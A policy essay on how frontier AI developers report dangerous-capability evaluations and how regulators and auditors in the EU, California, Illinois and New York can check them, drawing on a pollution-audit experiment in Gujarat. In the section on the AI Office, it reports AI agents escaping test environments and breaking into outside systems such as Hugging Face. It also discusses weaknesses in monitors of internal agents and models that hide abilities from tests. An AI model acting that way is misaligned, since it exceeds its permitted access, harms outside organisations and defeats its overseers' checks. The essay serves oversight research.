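*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports on frontier models from spring 2025. Its aims included finding changes in reporting that would noticeably improve readers' understanding and learning which recommendations developers would find hard to follow. The reports came out before STREAM, so their writers could not have tailored them to it. Later reports will be harder to interpret, because a company that knows the criteria can add a sentence addressing each one.

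STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer that ran a poor test and described it fully could get full marks. The description would still let readers see that the test was poor, but a company could advertise the score as if it were a grade for safety.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of broader guidance, AI 800-2, for public comment. It covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The guidance is voluntary, and because it deals only with automated benchmarks, it would not help a reader judge a human uplift study or a red-teaming exercise.

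California's law gives such documents some indirect force. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company can meet this duty with a few words, such as "We follow STREAM when reporting evaluations", which appears in a sample framework by METR. But that promise would bind the company. Anyone could grade its next report on chemical or biological risk against the STREAM checklist and, if the report fell short, ask the Attorney General to look into it.

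### What a template can supply

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and, since November 2025, on California's law. METR has placed it in the public domain, so any company may copy it. METR warns that it does not consider the document state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

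Much of what the Code requires from a framework is a "high-level description" of the company's processes, and a template can supply most of that. The Code also requires justifications and forecasts, which METR mostly leaves blank.

| Part of the framework | What a company could copy | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour | A list of practices, such as disclosing sample sizes and repeating tests under different conditions | Nothing |
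| Elicitation | Promises to fine-tune models, test helpful-only versions and try different scaffolds | Nothing |
| Trigger points for lighter tests | Each doubling of effective compute, each new phase of training after the first, and several others | Its justification for choosing them |
| Forecast of when a model will reach a higher risk tier | A sentence with gaps for the figures | Probabilities, dates, assumptions and uncertainties |
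| Harmful manipulation | A list of safeguards | A measurable risk tier |

A company could therefore adopt a respectable account of rigour and elicitation without having evaluated anything, and its framework would be almost identical to one from a company that kept every promise. The blanks are harder to fill convincingly, though a company could probably copy some of that text from a competitor.

Even METR's reasons can fit more than one decision. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the risk tier for AI research if it can complete machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, succeeding half the time. The November version raises this to 40 hours. Both versions give nearly the same explanation, that such a model could start a self-reinforcing cycle of AI progress that outpaces oversight. If the same reasoning can justify two thresholds that differ by a factor of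 five, it doesn't explain why the company chose either. METR did strengthen the security required at this tier, and it tells developers they can choose other tiers.

Copying isn't always a bad sign, because careless companies that copy a good template can end up promising more than they would have thought of themselves. Under METR's text, agents run until their performance starts to level off or the computing cost matches a skilled human's pay for the same task. This is more specific than the Code's general duty to minimise under-elicitation. If a company adopted it, an investigator with the test records could check whether the company had followed it.

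It cannot supply facts about a particular model, such as how many attempts the testers made, what they omitted, or how often their test detects a model known to be dangerous. Those facts belong in the report on each model. METR's outline of a model report, based on the Code's requirements, includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company can't copy these samples from a template, and they may reveal a broken tool or a misunderstood question that a summary would leave out.

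### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "We tested the model for cyber risk and found it acceptable." A reader who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of danger before the test has almost no basis for changing that estimate. The developer could instead have given the following account. All the figures are imaginary.

> Before testing, we estimated a 20 per cent chance that this model could break into a typical company network without expert help, because the previous model had come close. We tested three routes of attack, which account for about 70 per cent of the serious intrusions our security team reviewed last year. We did not test attacks that depend on deceiving employees. A version of the model that does not refuse requests made ten attempts at each of 60 tasks, with the tools our customers have and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It solved 14 tasks, and its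 score stopped rising at about 30 million tokens. We had decided in advance to add safeguards if it solved 20, counting any solution obtained by cheating. We also ran this test on 20 copies of an earlier model that we had trained to carry out such attacks, and it flagged 17 of them. We are releasing the model because we accept a remaining chance of danger of up to 10 per cent, a limit we set using our own judgement.

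The test caught 85 per cent of the trained copies but covered only 70 per cent of the ways in, so a reader can estimate the overall detection rate at 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60 per cent. By the formula used earlier, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. Because the test used only twenty copies, the true detection rate for such copies could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent, which would put the chance of danger after a pass between about 7 and 12 per cent.

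The reader can also disagree with the company in a specific way.

| What the company disclosed | What a reader could challenge |
|---|---|
| A 20 per cent chance of danger before testing | Whether the previous model's results justify a higher figure |
| Three routes covering 70 per cent of intrusions | Whether past attacks by people are a good guide to attacks by an AI model |
| A score that levelled off at 30 million tokens | Whether a different harness would raise it |
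| 17 of 20 trained copies flagged | Whether an ability is easier to find when the company has deliberately trained it in |
| A limit of 10 per cent | Whether the company should be the one to set it |

The fourth challenge could reverse the decision. A sceptic might think the test would catch only 60 per cent of models that had developed the ability by themselves or were trying to hide it. The overall detection rate would then be 42 per cent and the remaining chance of danger about 13 per cent, above the company's own limit. However, a model that is good at the untested kind of attack may also be good at the others, so the test could catch some of the models that this calculation counts as missed.

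A company could still game the disclosure by training copies that were unusually easy to catch. But it would have to do that deliberately, and describing the training would reveal what it had done.

This approach suits hacking better than most other risks, because a developer can train a model to attack a practice network and watch it succeed. For biological weapons, training such a model could itself be dangerous, and nobody could safely confirm that it worked. A developer could still report its coverage, effort and threshold, but it should say that its detection rate is largely a guess.

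### Danger, secrecy and cost

Publishing details of a test can help an attacker. Few criminals would learn much from reading that a company hadn't tested attacks based on deceiving employees, but naming an untested route to a biological weapon could give someone a new idea. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should withhold assumptions if publishing them would alert malicious actors to new threats. A company could then tell the public that it had tested five of the eight routes its experts identified, and name all eight only to the regulator.

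Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. A competitor could learn something from the design of a harness or the details of a training method, but much less from the number of attempts, the token limit or the share of trained copies flagged. The Code keeps information sent to the AI Office confidential, so secrecy is a better reason to shorten the public version than to leave information out of the official one. When something is missing from the public version, readers can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. Companies could at least mark each removal and give the reason for it.

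The cost depends on what the rule requires. Measuring a detection rate costs much more than writing down decisions that staff have already made, although computing is unlikely to be the main expense. At AISI's average of about $10 per run with 50 million tokens, the 600 attempts in the example would cost about $6,000, and repeating them on 20 trained copies would cost $120,000. Training the copies and paying skilled staff would add substantially to that. The largest developers could afford it for their most serious risks, but probably not for every update. The European Commission's text allows for this by making the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the risk.

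If developers must justify every minor choice, their documents grow long and the important choices become harder to find. Haddon-Cave saw this problem in the British military's padded safety cases. A regulator should probably ask for a few figures that affect the detection rate before it asks for a complete list of assumptions.

### Who would read it

Disclosure does little good if nobody reads it. More than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in that unit. They expected five to 15 companies to fall under the duties for systemic risk, which would mean roughly three to eight people per company if the unit's staff did nothing else. That may be enough to read a model report closely, but not to question every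 assumption in it. The chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years.

But a disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. Much of the criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports has come from individuals who read them closely and published their objections. A detection rate is more useful than the word "acceptable" to these readers and to a large customer deciding whether to buy.

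Specific statements also expose a company to more legal risk. Under California's ban on false or misleading statements, a prosecutor could much more easily disprove "the test flagged 17 of 20 copies" than "we found the risk acceptable". A company's lawyers will usually prefer the second statement for that reason, so few companies are likely to volunteer the first unless a rule requires it. Even then, readers of the published report would have to trust the company that there were 20 copies and that the test caught 17.

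## Who checks the evaluation

An outsider could check the imaginary hacking test described above in several ways. In a compliance check, they would compare the company's records with its plan to see whether it made ten attempts at each of the 60 tasks. In a replication check, they would rerun the test to see whether the model still solved about 14 of the tasks. In an adequacy check, they would judge whether the plan was good enough, for instance whether the company chose the right three routes of attack.

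An accountant could do much of a compliance check. Replicating the evaluation takes engineers, computing power and access to the model. An assessor judging whether the evaluation was adequate has to know how attackers work and which stronger tests the company could have run.

A compliance check is most useful when the plan is good. Suppose again that one report in four is compromised and always shows a pass, and that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing. If the test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, a compliance check that rules out tampering lowers the chance of danger after a pass from 7.5 to 2.4 per cent. If the test detects 40 per cent, the check lowers it only from 15 to 13 per cent.

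### Which checks the laws provide for

On September 9, 2026, California adopted two laws that concern auditors rather than developers. AB 1405 sets rules for people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 lets the state designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The table compares them with the earlier laws.

| Law | Compliance | Replication | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office can demand the records | The Commission can test the model or appoint experts to do so; the Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | The AI Office can find that an evaluation fell short of Article 55 |
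| California SB 53 | The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework | No duty; a false result could lead to a lawsuit | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaking the company's own framework is a violation | Same as California | None, though state regulations could require more detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | No duty to rerun a test | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Optional, with rules for the auditor | Optional | Optional, by organisations the state has designated |

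European officials can make all three checks, but they are not required to examine any particular model. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check every year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes. The check Illinois requires is the one that adds least when a company's plan is weak.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Under the final text of Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must hire a third party each year from January 1, 2028 to audit its compliance with the section containing its main safety duties. These duties include following a published framework, summarising risk assessments and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

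The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to its compliance procedures. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their job.

None of this requires the auditor to rerun an evaluation or judge whether it could have revealed a danger. A company whose framework promises a short multiple-choice test on laboratory technique complies by running that test. An auditor would have some basis for going further, because the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements. If a published result looked doubtful, the auditor might need the raw outputs, or a new run, to decide whether the company had misled anyone. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for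 the audit, but it doesn't specify whether those materials include the model itself.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count.

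Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law's final text entitles officials only to a redacted copy, even on request, although the National Law Review says they will get the full report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information, but must normally describe and justify what they removed.

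Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether the company skipped the audit, made a false statement or broke its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but a published list of deviations would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case.

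If Congress passes an equivalent law, developers may be able to avoid the state audit by following that law instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require independent audits and set a uniform national standard.

### A profession that has yet to form

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. James and Chase Malackowski object in The Korea Times that this is the entire qualification standard. Illinois has no licence for these auditors and no board to discipline bad ones, so in their view the act relies on a profession that does not exist.

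The Malackowskis think the large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework but will struggle to combine that method with expertise in frontier models. Specialised evaluators have the expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis say the act forbids. That seems too strong, because the act forbids a financial interest, which a research relationship need not involve. The Malackowskis also run a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in the profession they want to build.

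The Malackowskis' historical examples give some reason for patience. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electricity was burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that their goods were safe. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped build the profession of auditing company accounts. Illinois has likewise created demand for auditors, which may persuade people to train for the work. But the Malackowskis say that reliable measurement comes before the profession. An electrical laboratory could see whether a product caught fire, while AI auditors will often have to use benchmarks that give conflicting results for the same danger.

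### California's rules for auditors

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess the controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 doesn't require audits of frontier developers, the registry may have little effect on them unless the legislature adds that requirement.

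In some respects, the independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An audit firm can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must also list its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. Without that list, a reader might take a clean audit as proof that the auditor had examined everything.

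The competence rules are looser. Applicants name the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate, but they don't have to pass an exam. They must follow widely recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The final law doesn't set those standards, though it lets the agency adopt some later and remove auditors who break the rules.

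SB 813 comes closer to an adequacy check. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable methods. Such an organisation could therefore do more than check whether a company followed its own plan.

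Developers don't have to hire such an auditor, however, and those that do can pay it directly at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law does offer a modest incentive, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Since the audit isn't conclusive, judges should be less likely to do what Edelman criticised in discrimination cases, which was to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of fairness.

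### Safety plans that promise little

New York's RAISE Act only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. Schwab objects in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer can comply equally well by using rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". She also points to a perverse incentive for companies to reduce their legal risk by promising less, because breaking their own framework is a violation.

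Schwab wants New York to require outside assessors to check compliance, replicate the developer's capability results, attack its safeguards and judge whether the framework is adequate. The state would accredit the assessors, and confidentiality agreements could not keep their findings from regulators. She accepts that adequacy is the hardest thing to judge, because no authoritative standard exists, but thinks the legislature should require the assessments first and let regulators write the criteria later. This would give regulators a reason to develop criteria, but until they did, two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework.

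Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with High cyber ability and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

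The Midas Project could not sue, because only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties in court under SB 53. Even a successful case would have settled only a narrow question about what OpenAI had promised. Neither side had to show whether the company's cyber evaluations were good enough. A company can also prevent the same accusation by rewriting the ambiguous sentence in its favour.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

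European officials don't have to accept the developer's plan as the standard. Since August 2, 2026, they have been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, the European Commission can run its own evaluation of the model. An implementing regulation sets out how the Commission gets access to the model and how it can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. Developers have more reason to look for dangers first if they know officials may run tests that the developers didn't choose.

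The penalties are also much larger than in Illinois. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

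So far the Office has mostly asked questions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24.

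In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The immediate cause was a series of escapes from test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. At that point the Commission had found no breach of the AI Act and imposed no sanction.

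On November 6 the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists that officials were still analysing the earlier replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said formal investigations were a possible next step and that several American states, which she did not name, were already investigating.

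Virkkunen also said that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, but that requirement comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. If the Office questions a company's use of an exception, the Office's decision will probably be better evidence of how seriously it takes outside evaluation than the number of letters it has sent.

The Office may also face a legal challenge. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exclusion covers the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Officials can still ask for a model's test records after its release, but that is late for a danger that arises during testing.

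Staffing will limit how many models the Office can examine closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, compared with about 40 in the Office's AI safety unit.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Illinois and California let developers choose and pay their auditors. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment there, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

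Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, each plant received an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

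Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The repeated measurements showed that the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Even if every plant they flagged was a real violator, the audits caught only about 12 per cent of violators, and 56 per cent of the plants that passed were over the limit. A clean audit was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied.

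Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. More honest audits also led the plants to pollute less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

The new system changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also took place in one state, under a scheme with a long record of false reporting, and AI auditors may be more honest to begin with. But they will have few possible clients. If five developers need a yearly audit, an auditor that offends one of them loses a fifth of the market.

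The main difference from AI auditing is that Gujarat's auditors had instruments and a numerical limit. Their problem was dishonest reporting, which independent pay and repeated measurements could largely solve. An AI auditor with the same incentives may truthfully report that a company ran its tests but still have no good way to judge whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

Illinois could copy part of the design fairly cheaply. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay their share of the state's cost of administering the act. With an amendment, the state could collect audit fees in the same way, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each company.

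### Deeper access to the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader audit than the one in Illinois. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims using confidential information, including how it trained its models and made its decisions. They could also choose their own evaluation measures instead of only validating the company's, so the audit would cover whether the company's evaluations were adequate.

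The proposal sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, with more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither that level nor the third is feasible yet. Readers would learn more from an audit's assurance level than from the word "audited", because they would see that even a careful audit today leaves room for deception.

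To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the proposal includes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to a model. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, like the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. They call for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

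*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. An outside team that tests a model through an online connection can't see whether the company's monitors would notice an agent misbehaving in the company's own systems. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that access matters, although one person testing some of the systems can't show how many vulnerabilities remained.

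In the second, harder trial, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. This would clearly improve on METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the published post. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed.

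The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded assessments. The proposal compares these to on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but inspectors in those industries have a legal right to enter. An AI evaluator has access because the company agreed to it, and the company could narrow that access after an embarrassing report. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, though each new one would need time to learn the systems.

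California leaves more of the initiative for checking to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They see the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to detailed rules that may prove wrong, and they consider the level of detail in frameworks an important early choice.

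This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but so far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It has no scheduled outside check, and officials can't verify results by reading a summary of them. The Carnegie report itself says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. SB 813 could help, but only if developers choose to hire the organisations that the state designates.

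### Theater at one remove

Sceptics reply that an auditor can work as superficially as a developer can, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod safety case. Power's criticism of auditing also fits the Illinois law closely, because an auditor who can't judge an evaluation will tend to check the records instead. Readers might even trust a weak evaluation more because an auditor has signed a report about it.

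Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry and warn that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The auditor of auditors they propose would help, but the same problem could recur if it only reads the auditors' files. In Gujarat, engineers avoided this by going back to the factory and measuring the smoke themselves.

AI regulators could do something similar with replication. Suppose a developer reports 50 evaluations and has misreported five of them. If a regulator picks ten at random and has another team rerun them, there is about a 69 per cent chance that at least one of the five is among them. The developer wouldn't know in advance which ten would be picked, so it couldn't do only those properly. The reruns would need enough attempts to distinguish a false report from ordinary variation. They would also need the same model version and harness, so the regulator would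 have to require companies to preserve both.

It is harder to check a test's adequacy by rerunning it, because rerunning a poor test only confirms its result. For hacking, an outside team, instead of the developer, could prepare the deliberately dangerous copies, mix them with harmless ones, and ask the developer to find the dangerous ones. Readers would not have to take the developer's word for its detection rate. For biological weapons, where such copies would be too dangerous to make, assessors would still have to rely mainly on expert judgement.

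Few people have that expertise, and they often move between the institutions involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its conclusions. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a bad test. If regulators instead required a waiting period and had a separate team rerun randomly chosen tests, they could use these experts' knowledge without relying entirely on their independence.
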